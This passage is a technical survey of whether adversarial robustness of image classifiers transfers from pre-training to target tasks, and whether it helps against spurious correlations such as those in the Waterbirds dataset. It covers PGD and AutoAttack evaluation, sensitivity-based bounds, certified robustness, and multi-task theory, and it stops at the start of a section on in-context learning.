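# Does adversarial robustness carry over from pre-training, and does it protect against spurious correlations?

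## Adversarial perturbations, pre-training and spurious correlations

Neural networks that classify images have two well-documented weaknesses. First, someone who knows the network can make it misclassify an image by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example, and a network that resists them adversarially robust. Second, networks learn spurious correlations, which are patterns in the training data that have nothing to do with the task. For example, if most of the gulls in the training photographs sit on water, a network may learn to recognise water. Most practitioners now adapt a network that somebody else trained on a large, general collection of images instead of training their own from scratch, and they may inherit its strengths and weaknesses.

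### The two parts of a classifier

A classifier takes an image x, which to a computer is a list of d numbers, and returns one score per class. The images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072. Most image classifiers end in a linear layer, and Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, accordingly write them as

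f(x) = W g(x).

The extractor g is the part of the network that turns the image into a vector of features, and the head W is a matrix with one row per class. The score for class y is the inner product of row W_y with g(x), and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights in both parts to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The split matters because one can take an extractor that someone else trained and train a head for it on one's own data.

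### Norm-bounded perturbations

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image to try to make f(x + δ) rank a wrong class first. A budget ε limits the size of the perturbation, so that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in some stated norm. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes over all d values, so an attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation in a few of them. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, so an attacker can change every value at once by up to ε.

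Most published results use ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually rescales these to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by 8 levels, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that uses this budget for CIFAR-10, as well as an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, the ℓ2 budget is just over two levels per value. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the leaderboard's ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

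Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that it takes a great deal of random noise to fool a typical network, but that for virtually any image the network classifies correctly, some tiny, specially chosen perturbation will fool it. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) report that a normally trained CIFAR-10 network has 96.0% accuracy on clean test images and 0.0% when attacked with perturbations of at most 8/255.

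### Attacks and robust accuracy

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute this for a network of useful size, and Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Evaluators instead run an attack and report the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. A better attack might cause more errors, so the published figure is an upper bound on the ideal one.

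The basic attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Its sign shows, for each colour value, whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
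3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or left the valid range (the projection), and return to the second step.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign ∇ₓ L(f(x_t), y) ).

Mądry and colleagues tested one of their own CIFAR-10 networks against three attacks, each allowed to change pixel values by up to 8 levels. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against 7 PGD steps of 2 levels each, and 45.8% against 20 PGD steps.

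For years this dependence on the attacker's effort made weak defences look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced much of this problem to two features of ordinary PGD: its fixed step size, which leaves the attack stuck if chosen poorly, and the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the probability of the predicted class to 1, and the gradient of the loss then rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. PGD has no direction to follow and fails, which makes the network look robust when it isn't.

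Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. For all but one of 49 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models, including a CIFAR-10 defence whose robust accuracy fell from a reported 31.4% to zero.

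RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard evaluation, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as the benchmark widely considered most reliable. RobustBench excludes networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop inside them, because such designs often hinder the standard attacks without making the network much more robust. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors pick out nearly all the altered images. This objection matters more for defending a deployed system than for comparing training methods, where a common standard is more important than a realistic attack. In older papers, robust accuracies measured with PGD alone are often a few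 points too high, and sometimes much more.

### Adversarial training

The most durable defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for all the network's weights and E for the average over the data. At each training step the program runs PGD against the current weights to approximate the inner maximum, and then updates the weights on the perturbed images. A common variant, TRADES, trains on the clean images and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and the perturbed version.

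Adversarial training with the usual ten PGD steps takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary training, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), because each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Hendrycks and colleagues put the figure at ten times or more. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. Clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower on average for the 41 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 that had a published ordinary result for exactly the same architecture. Robustness has improved a good deal. The network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.0% under AutoAttack, while the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% on clean images.

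### Pre-training and adaptation

Pre-training means training a network on a source task, often ImageNet, before adapting it to a target task. The old head scores the source task's classes, so the user replaces it with a new head for the target classes. Linear probing trains only the new head and keeps the extractor fixed. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Adversarial fine-tuning is adversarial training on the target task, starting from the pre-trained network. It usually updates all the weights, though some experiments train only the head.

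A linear probe leaves the pre-trained extractor unchanged, while full fine-tuning can overwrite it. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two on ten pairs of datasets. On images like those in the target training set, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and linear probing 83%. On images from a different distribution, full fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%. Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features only along directions that the training data cover, so the new head no longer fits the unchanged part. None of the tests involved an attacker, but they show that an extractor can lose good properties during adaptation.

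The practical reason to hope that robustness survives adaptation is that one laboratory could then spend the tenfold compute on adversarial training once, and everyone who adapted its network would benefit.

Studies of whether robustness "transfers" use three different kinds of experiment. The first kind starts from a network with ordinary pre-training and does all the adversarial training on the target task. The starting network has little or no robustness to pass on, so the experiment tests whether ordinary features are a good starting point for adversarial fine-tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* mostly covers this case, since 35 of its 40 pre-trained models had no adversarial pre-training.

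A stricter test uses adversarial training only during pre-training on the source task. Adaptation to the target task then uses only clean images, through linear probing or full fine-tuning. If the adapted network resists attacks better than an ordinarily pre-trained network adapted the same way, the difference must have come from pre-training. Nern and colleagues work mainly in this setting, with linear probes.

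Other experiments use adversarial training in both pre-training and fine-tuning, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they introduced adversarial pre-training. High robust accuracy is then weak evidence by itself that robustness carried over, because adversarial training on the target task would have produced some robustness anyway. The relevant measure is the improvement over the same adversarial training from random initial weights. Security researchers also use "transfer" in a different sense, for attack images made against one network that fool another.

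A single mathematical property runs through the theory of all this. A function is smooth, in the sense used here, if its output changes little when its input changes a little, and a Lipschitz constant measures how little. The extractor g has Lipschitz constant C if

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ C ‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′. With C = 2, a perturbation of size 0.5 moves the features by at most 1. Often only the neighbourhood of actual images matters, and then a local version of the constant, which holds within distance ε of an image, is enough. Nern and colleagues note that computing even the local constant is intractable for general networks, so experimenters estimate sensitivity with attacks.

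### Spurious correlations and Waterbirds

A core feature determines the label, as a bird's shape determines its species. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but does not help determine it. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, formalize this distinction by requiring the label to be independent of the spurious features given the core features. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, so it works only as long as the correlation holds. A network is stable against spurious correlations if its accuracy does not drop when such a correlation weakens or reverses.

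The standard test case is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset built to have exactly one known shortcut. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto a background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, while in the test set each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

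Label and background together define four groups. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists their sizes:

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

In *Just Train Twice* (2021), the minority groups, where the background points to the wrong label, are "(land background, waterbird)" and "(water background, landbird)". Together they hold 240 of the 4,795 training images. A classifier that used only the background would therefore get 95% of the training set and half of the test set right, but would misclassify every image in both minority groups. Average accuracy on data like the training set would hide this failure almost completely. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst, would be zero.

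Real networks fall between the extremes. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a common image network, from pre-trained weights in the ordinary way. It classified every training image correctly, including those from minority groups. Its average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Sagawa and colleagues also use CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, in the same way. The label is blond or dark hair, the spurious feature is gender, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

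### Two separate questions

Moving a gull from a lake to a forest changes thousands of colour values by far more than 8 levels, so a guarantee about small perturbations does not cover it. A network could hold every one of its Waterbirds predictions steady under attack and still label each gull in a bamboo forest a landbird. Another could recognise gulls on any background and lose them all to a perturbation nobody can see. Robust accuracy and worst-group accuracy therefore need separate measurements, and the title contains two questions, either of which could have the answer yes or no whatever the answer to the other:

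- Does a network that has gone through a given kind of pre-training reach higher robust accuracy on the target task than one with the same adaptation but without that pre-training?
- Does adversarial robustness, wherever it came from, give a network higher worst-group accuracy when its training data contain a spurious correlation?

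## How an extractor's sensitivity limits the robustness of a classifier built on it

Linear probing is the simplest case for studying whether robustness carries over, because the extractor g does not change. A perturbation of the image can change the class scores only by changing the features g(x), so a classifier whose features barely change should be hard to fool. Nern and colleagues proved two theorems based on this observation, which hold however the extractor was pre-trained. The first limits how much an attack can raise the average loss. The second gives a test for individual images, and if an image passes, the attack cannot change its prediction.

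### The bound on the loss

Both theorems depend on how far an attack can move the features. For each image, take the perturbation within the budget that moves the feature vector furthest. The average of these largest movements over n images is the adversarial sensitivity score:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ)‖₂.

The score needs neither labels nor a head, so a user can measure it on the images of a target task before training anything. The budget can use any norm, but the distance between feature vectors is always Euclidean.

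The theorem compares the clean loss L, which is the expected loss on unperturbed images, with the adversarial loss L_adv, the expected loss when an attacker picks the worst perturbation for every image. With probability at least 1 − ρ over the draw of the n images,

L_adv − L ≤ C₁ · ‖W‖ · S + C₂ · √( log(2/ρ) / 2n ).

Here C₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the class scores, C₂ is an upper limit on the loss, and ‖W‖ is a norm of the head's weight matrix. For cross-entropy, ‖W‖ is the length of the longest row of W. C₁ is 2 because cross-entropy is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the scores, minus the score of the correct class. If no score changes by more than t, neither term changes by more than t, so the loss changes by at most 2t.

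The proof has four steps:

1. Let Dᵢ be the amount by which the worst perturbation raises the loss on image i. It lies between 0 and C₂. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how far the average of the Dᵢ can stray from its expected value, L_adv − L. This produces the square-root term.
2. Because the loss is Lipschitz, Dᵢ is at most C₁ times the change in the class scores.
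3. The change in one class's score is the inner product of that class's row of W with the movement of the features. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. No score can therefore change by more than the longest row's length times the length of the movement.
4. The perturbation that raises the loss most may not be the one that moves the features furthest, but it cannot move them further than that. Substituting the largest movement gives S.

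Hoeffding's inequality requires images that were not used to train the classifier. With 10,000 such images and ρ = 0.05, the sampling term is about 0.014 times C₂. For the average losses on one fixed set of images, this term disappears and the bound always holds. Nern and colleagues used this version in their experiments.

### The test for a single prediction

Suppose the classifier assigns image x to class y. Its lead over a rival class j is f(x)_y − f(x)_j, which equals the inner product of W_y − W_j with the features. When the features move, Cauchy-Schwarz again limits the damage: the lead cannot shrink by more than ‖W_y − W_j‖₂ times the length of the movement. The prediction therefore stays the same if every perturbation within the budget satisfies

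‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ < min over j ≠ y of ( f(x)_y − f(x)_j ) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂.

The right-hand side is the normalised margin, which is the distance in feature space from g(x) to the nearest decision boundary. If the predicted class leads another class by 2 and their rows of W differ by a vector of length 1.5, the distance to the boundary between them is 2/1.5, or 1.33. The margin is the smallest of these distances across all other classes, and the runner-up does not always give the smallest. A class that trails by 3, but whose row differs by a vector of length 3, has a boundary only 1.0 away.

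An image that fails the test may still be safe, because the test ignores the direction in which the features move. Suppose an attack moves the features in the first example by 2, which exceeds the limit of 1.33. The lead shrinks by the full 1.5 × 2 = 3 only if the features move straight toward the boundary, and it doesn't change if they move parallel to the boundary. The prediction flips only if the direction of movement is within about 48 degrees of the direct path.

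A prediction can pass the test and still be wrong, because passing shows only that the prediction is stable. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robustness guarantees, a model that is confidently wrong about an image will stay confidently wrong throughout the guaranteed neighbourhood. A prediction that relies on a shortcut can also pass, because the test does not depend on what the features represent.

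### Linear probes on two robust extractors

Nern and colleagues took two adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, one trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and one on ImageNet. They trained linear probes on clean images from three target tasks: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (28 by 28 greyscale pictures of clothing and accessories) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene, such as forests and streets). They then attacked the classifiers with 20 steps of PGD. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 extractor and 1/255 for the ImageNet one, because enlarging small images to the ImageNet network's input size creates blocks of identical pixels.

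| Extractor | Target task | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images passing the margin test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
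| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

On images from their own source tasks, the CIFAR-100 extractor had a score of 1.0 and the ImageNet extractor 1.27. Classifiers kept much of the robustness when the extractor's score on the target images stayed close to its source score, and lost nearly all of it when the score rose more than tenfold. The Fashion-MNIST classifier built on the ImageNet extractor got 87% of clean images right but none under attack, even though the extractor had been adversarially trained and the attacker could change each colour value by only one level.

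Scores are comparable only within one extractor, because multiplying all the features by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten leaves the classifier unchanged but makes the score ten times higher. Even within one extractor, the score does not rank tasks by robust accuracy. On the CIFAR-100 extractor, Fashion-MNIST has twice the score of CIFAR-10 but higher robust accuracy, because robust accuracy also depends on how far the head separates the classes. The score is more useful as a warning sign, which appears when it is far higher on the target images than on the source images.

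None of these six experiments includes an ordinarily pre-trained extractor for comparison. This matters little at 8/255, where ordinary networks have almost no robust accuracy. But an ordinary network may have some at 1/255, so we can't tell how much adversarial pre-training contributed to the 85.3% on Intel Image.

A smaller experiment by Nern and colleagues does have such a control. They used dSprites, which contains 737,280 synthetic pictures of simple shapes, and pre-trained a small network to predict a shape's orientation. Linear heads then predicted the shape's scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. At an attack budget of 16/255, the sensitivity score was 29.25 for a network with random weights, 23.80 after ordinary pre-training and 2.29 after adversarial pre-training. The attack's effect on the prediction error, divided by the norm of the head, ranged from 1.20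 to 3.32 after ordinary pre-training and from 0.02 to 0.10 after adversarial pre-training. Differences in feature scale could distort this comparison somewhat, but the gap is large and appears on all four tasks.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), by other researchers, also reports strong correlations between an extractor's vulnerability before and after linear probing, across extractors with different kinds of pre-training.

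### How loose the theorems are

The bound held in all six experiments, but it limited the rise in loss only to between about 12 and 55 times the actual increase. For CIFAR-10 on the CIFAR-100 extractor, the attack raised the cross-entropy by 0.74, and the longest row of W had length 4.4. Dividing 0.74 by 2 × 4.4 gives 0.08, which is below the sensitivity score of 0.98, as the theorem requires. Equivalently, the theorem allowed the loss to rise by about 8.6. That limit rules out very little, since a classifier that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a cross-entropy of only 2.3. The bound is loose because the proof assumes the worst case for the loss, the head and the features at once.

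The margin test is also strict. For CIFAR-10 on the CIFAR-100 extractor, 42.2% of the test images withstood the attack but only 13.4% passed the margin test, so at least 28.8% withstood the attack without passing. Every image that passed also withstood the attack. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't guarantee that those images are robust, because Nern and colleagues also used PGD to measure how far the features moved, and a stronger attack might push some of the passing images over their limit. Nern and colleagues suggest that attacks on the extractor could yield guarantees for the adapted classifier, but that would require a proven upper limit on the movement, which no attack provides.

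The bound contains the norm of W, which suggests penalising large weights in the head. With such a penalty, the longest row for CIFAR-10 on the CIFAR-100 extractor shrank from 4.4 to 2.1, and the attack raised the loss by 0.46 instead of 0.74. This fits the bound but does not show that more predictions withstood the attack, because halving every weight in a head would halve all the scores and usually soften an attack's effect on the loss without changing the classifier's decisions or the normalised margin.

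### Why the score rises on unfamiliar images

The ImageNet extractor was most sensitive on the two tasks with tiny images, which Nern and colleagues had enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels. To see how much of this came from the enlargement, they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment at smaller sizes:

| Input size | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
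| 128 × 128 | 12.7 | 86% | 57% |
| 64 × 64 | 8.2 | 64% | 48% |

At the full size, about one in six correctly classified images withstood the attack. At 64 by 64 pixels, three in four did, but the classifier got far fewer clean images right. Even at that size, the score was more than six times its value on ImageNet, so enlargement accounts for only part of the problem. Low-resolution photographs also differ from the detailed ones the extractor was trained on, whatever their size in pixels.

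Nern and colleagues also corrupted the CIFAR-100 images at increasing strengths and trained new heads on the CIFAR-100 extractor. The strongest noise and the strongest blur lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount, from 67.3% to 63.6% and 63.9% respectively. Blur reduced robustness more, which showed in the score but not in clean accuracy. Noise raised the score from 0.835 to 0.949 and lowered robust accuracy from 46.8% to 40.9%, while blur raised the score to 1.195 and lowered robust accuracy to 35.5%.

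### What happens when fine-tuning changes the extractor

Both inequalities hold for any network of the form W g(x), including one that has been fully fine-tuned. But full fine-tuning changes g, so a score measured on the original extractor may not predict the robustness of the fine-tuned network. Nern and colleagues therefore compared linear probing with full fine-tuning and with a two-stage method that Kumar and colleagues proposed, which trains the head first and then updates all the weights. All the training used clean images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

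| Extractor and target task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 84% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40% | 95% / 36% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% | 89.2% / 27.1% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% | 98.5% / 44.5% |
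| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 95.6% / 73.9% |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% | 93.9% / 85.9% |

With the CIFAR-100 extractor, fine-tuning all the weights raised clean accuracy by 10 points or more and always reduced robustness. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 23 points but removed nearly all the robust accuracy, as the sensitivity score rose from 0.98 to 8.93. With the ImageNet extractor, fine-tuning increased robustness instead. On Fashion-MNIST, probing followed by fine-tuning cut the sensitivity score from 53.2 to 5.1 and raised robust accuracy from zero to 73.9%.

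Fine-tuning on clean images plausibly destroys robustness where the extractor still has it, and helps where the extractor was never robust on such images. Nern and colleagues suggest that a high score before adaptation may indicate that fine-tuning is the better choice. The evidence is thin, because it comes from only two extractors and all the gains occurred at a budget of 1/255. The gains may not hold under an attack eight times as large.

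The head also affects robustness after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-100 extractor was less sensitive after the two-stage method than after full fine-tuning (6.44 against 8.93), but the attack raised the classifier's loss more (by 14.1 against 8.7). The longest row of the head had length 4.42 after the two-stage method and 1.31 after full fine-tuning, and the bound depends on the product of this length and the extractor's sensitivity.

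Robustness also depends on when fine-tuning stops. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an ordinarily pre-trained vision transformer and repeatedly measured its robustness during training, again using attacks with a budget of 1/255. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Full fine-tuning and three methods that train only a few of the weights followed a similar pattern. The results also show that an extractor without adversarial pre-training can have some robustness at this small budget. As a rule of thumb, *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) suggests leaving the extractor unchanged and training only the head on attacked images when ordinary linear probing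 already gives good clean accuracy, because this approach preserves robustness best on such tasks.

### Replacing the measured score with a proven limit

A robustness guarantee requires an upper limit on how far an attack can move the features, and work on such limits predates the theorems of Nern and colleagues. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved nearly the same margin test in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, using the extractor's Lipschitz constant times the size of the perturbation instead of the measured movement. If the constant is a true upper limit, no attack within the budget can change the classification of an image that passes the test.

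The usual way to obtain the constant is to multiply the constants of the individual layers. Brau and colleagues note that the result is typically far too large, because it is calculated as if every layer amplified the same perturbation as much as it could. For a normally trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the computed constant was about 40 times their estimate of the true one. Using a single constant for all inputs instead of a local one for each image contributed only a further factor of 1.13.

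Researchers have since tightened these estimates. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) computes a Lipschitz constant for the difference between each pair of class scores, since these differences decide the prediction. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the naive method certified barely 1% of images against perturbations of size 1.58, while the pairwise method certified a significant share.

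*REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) adapts the idea to pre-trained extractors that a company runs on its own servers, where customers see only the features. For a given image, the customer calculates how far the features can move without changing the head's prediction and sends that number to the company. The company then uses binary search to find the largest perturbation size for which a proven limit on the movement stays below the customer's number. At each step, it computes this limit by bounding every feature between two linear functions of the input. This gives the customer a certified radius for their classifier without the company having to reveal the extractor's weights.

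Qu and colleagues also pre-trained an extractor with a penalty on the product of its layers' constants. After pre-training on Tiny-ImageNet and adaptation to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, its average certified radius was 0.275, compared with 0.014 for an adversarially pre-trained extractor and 0.011 for an ordinary one. Adversarial pre-training therefore barely increased the certified radius. It may still have improved robustness against actual attacks, because a network can resist attacks well even when its robustness is hard to prove.

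### Other heads, and a limit that applies to all of them

Nern and colleagues need a linear head because their proofs apply Cauchy-Schwarz to the rows of W. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?*, require only that the loss be Lipschitz as a function of the features, with some constant M_C. Their bound is

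L_adv − L ≤ M_C · √( 2 − 2τ( ln(M + 1) − L_con ) ).

The adversarial contrastive loss, L_con, is low when an image and its attacked version have features pointing in nearly the same direction and the features of M other images point elsewhere. The setting τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes the attacked version from the other images. Like the sensitivity score, L_con requires no labels.

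To use this result without retraining a large model, Liu and colleagues trained a small network with the contrastive loss to clean up each image before it reached a fixed extractor with ordinary pre-training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 10 steps of PGD rose from 2.83% to 47.99%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.56% to 79.31%. Robust accuracy dropped to 40.31% with 20 steps, so 10 steps were too few for the attack to reach its full strength. They also report 66.05% under AutoAttack. Accuracy should not be higher under a stronger attack than under plain PGD, so AutoAttack probably failed against this design, and 40.31% is the safer upper limit on robust accuracy.

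Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, dropped the remaining conditions on the head. If the head's decision stays the same when the features move by at most r, and the extractor has local Lipschitz constant C, then the classifier withstands perturbations up to r/C. They call the theorem "somewhat trivial", and it follows in one line from the definitions. Making C smaller does not automatically make the classifier more robust, because it also pulls the classes closer together in feature space, which shrinks r. An extractor that returned the same features for every image would have a sensitivity score of zero, but a classifier built on it could not tell the classes apart.

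Khan and colleagues trained extractors with a penalty whenever random noise moved the features too far, then fitted different heads to the fixed features. The most robust model combined this penalty with a head that compares each image with one typical example per class. On MNIST, it kept about 52.9% accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.20, while all the models without the penalty essentially collapsed. The result is only empirical, because random noise cannot reveal the worst perturbation, and the source and target tasks were the same.

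A head's robustness also depends on how far apart the extractor places the classes. *CANDOR* (2026), a study of fixed extractors for medical images, proves that when any Lipschitz head separates two images with opposite labels, its margin divided by its Lipschitz constant is at most half the distance between their feature vectors. If the feature vectors of a scan with a disease and one without it are 1.0 apart, no such head can guarantee both scans a tolerance of more than 0.5, however it was trained. An extractor therefore has to keep the features steady under attack and also place the target task's classes well apart, even though it may never have seen those classes during pre-training.

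## Proofs that robustness can carry over to unseen tasks

The bounds based on an extractor's sensitivity assume that the extractor already exists, so they don't show when adversarial pre-training will produce one that works for an unseen task. Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*, proved a guarantee for an extractor trained on many source tasks at once. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved one for networks that learn a new task from a few clean examples without further training.

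### One extractor for many source tasks

Watkins and colleagues consider t source tasks with n labelled examples each, and a target task with m examples. Their main assumption is that a single ideal extractor suits all of these tasks, so that each task needs only its own head. Training has two stages:

1. Adversarial training on all the source tasks together produces one extractor and t heads.
2. The extractor then stays fixed, and adversarial training on the target task produces a new head.

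The second stage trains far fewer weights than the first, but each attack still has to run through the whole network. Both stages use attacked examples, so the theorem does not cover linear probes trained on clean images.

The theorem limits the excess risk, which is the trained classifier's adversarial loss on the target task minus the loss of the ideal extractor with its best head. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

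(1/ν) · √( d·C_g/(n·t) + d·C_W/n ) + √( k·C_W/m ) + η.

Here d is the number of values in an input and k is the number of features. C_g and C_W measure the complexity of the extractors and heads that training can choose from. ν and η measure how well the source tasks cover the target task.

The extractor is usually by far the most complex part, and its term in the bound shrinks as the total number of source examples, n·t, grows. The target examples are needed only to learn a head. This formalizes the hope that one laboratory can do most of the training needed for robustness on everyone else's behalf.

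More source tasks lower the bound only up to a point, because each one also needs its own head. If the extractors are 1,000 times as complex as the heads, the two terms under the first root are equal at 1,000 tasks, and adding infinitely many more would reduce the root by only about 29%. Watkins and colleagues believe that the term for the source heads is an artifact of their proof method.

The source part of the limit is roughly √d times larger than in the same theory without an attacker, or about 55 times larger for CIFAR-10 images. This factor arises because the proof replaces the infinitely many perturbations of each training image with a finite grid of perturbed copies, fine enough that every perturbation is close to some copy. Since the extractor and the head are both Lipschitz, nearby inputs have similar losses, so it is enough to control the loss on the grid. The number of grid points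 grows exponentially with d, but the limit depends on the square root of that number's logarithm, which gives the factor of √d. For the target head, the attack acts on k features instead of d input values, so the factor is only about √k.

All of these terms shrink faster if some available extractor and heads have zero adversarial loss. The square roots then disappear, so quadrupling the number of target examples cuts the target term to a quarter instead of a half.

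### Why the source tasks must be diverse

Take any extractor g′, give it the best possible heads, and measure how much higher its adversarial loss is than the ideal extractor's. Call this its shortfall. The source tasks are diverse enough for the target if every g′ satisfies

target shortfall ≤ (1/ν) · (average source shortfall) + η.

In other words, any extractor that does badly on the target task must also do noticeably worse on the source tasks. Otherwise pre-training would not rule it out. Suppose the ideal extractor has one feature for shape and one for colour, and all the source tasks depend on shape alone. An extractor whose shape feature stays steady under attack but whose colour feature changes a lot has no source shortfall. If the target task depends on colour, the extractor's target shortfall is large, and the inequality holds only with a large η, however many more source tasks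 about shape are added.

The condition involves true losses over all possible extractors, so a user cannot check it in practice. Watkins and colleagues leave open how to choose the source tasks that help most. They also assume that the inputs of all tasks come from the same distribution and that only the labels differ. The guarantee therefore does not cover cases like the ImageNet extractor of Nern and colleagues, which lost nearly all its robustness on enlarged Fashion-MNIST images. The guarantee is also relative to the ideal extractor, so it is weak if even that extractor is easy to attack.

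### Learning from clean examples in the prompt

A transformer is a network that takes in a sequence of items and combines information across them with an operation called attention. Given labelled examples of a task, called demonstrations, followed by an unlabelled query, a suitably pre-trained transformer can label the query without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. It allows a strict test of whether robustness carries over to new tasks, in which all the adversarial training takes place beforehand, the demonstrations are clean, and the attacker changes only the query.

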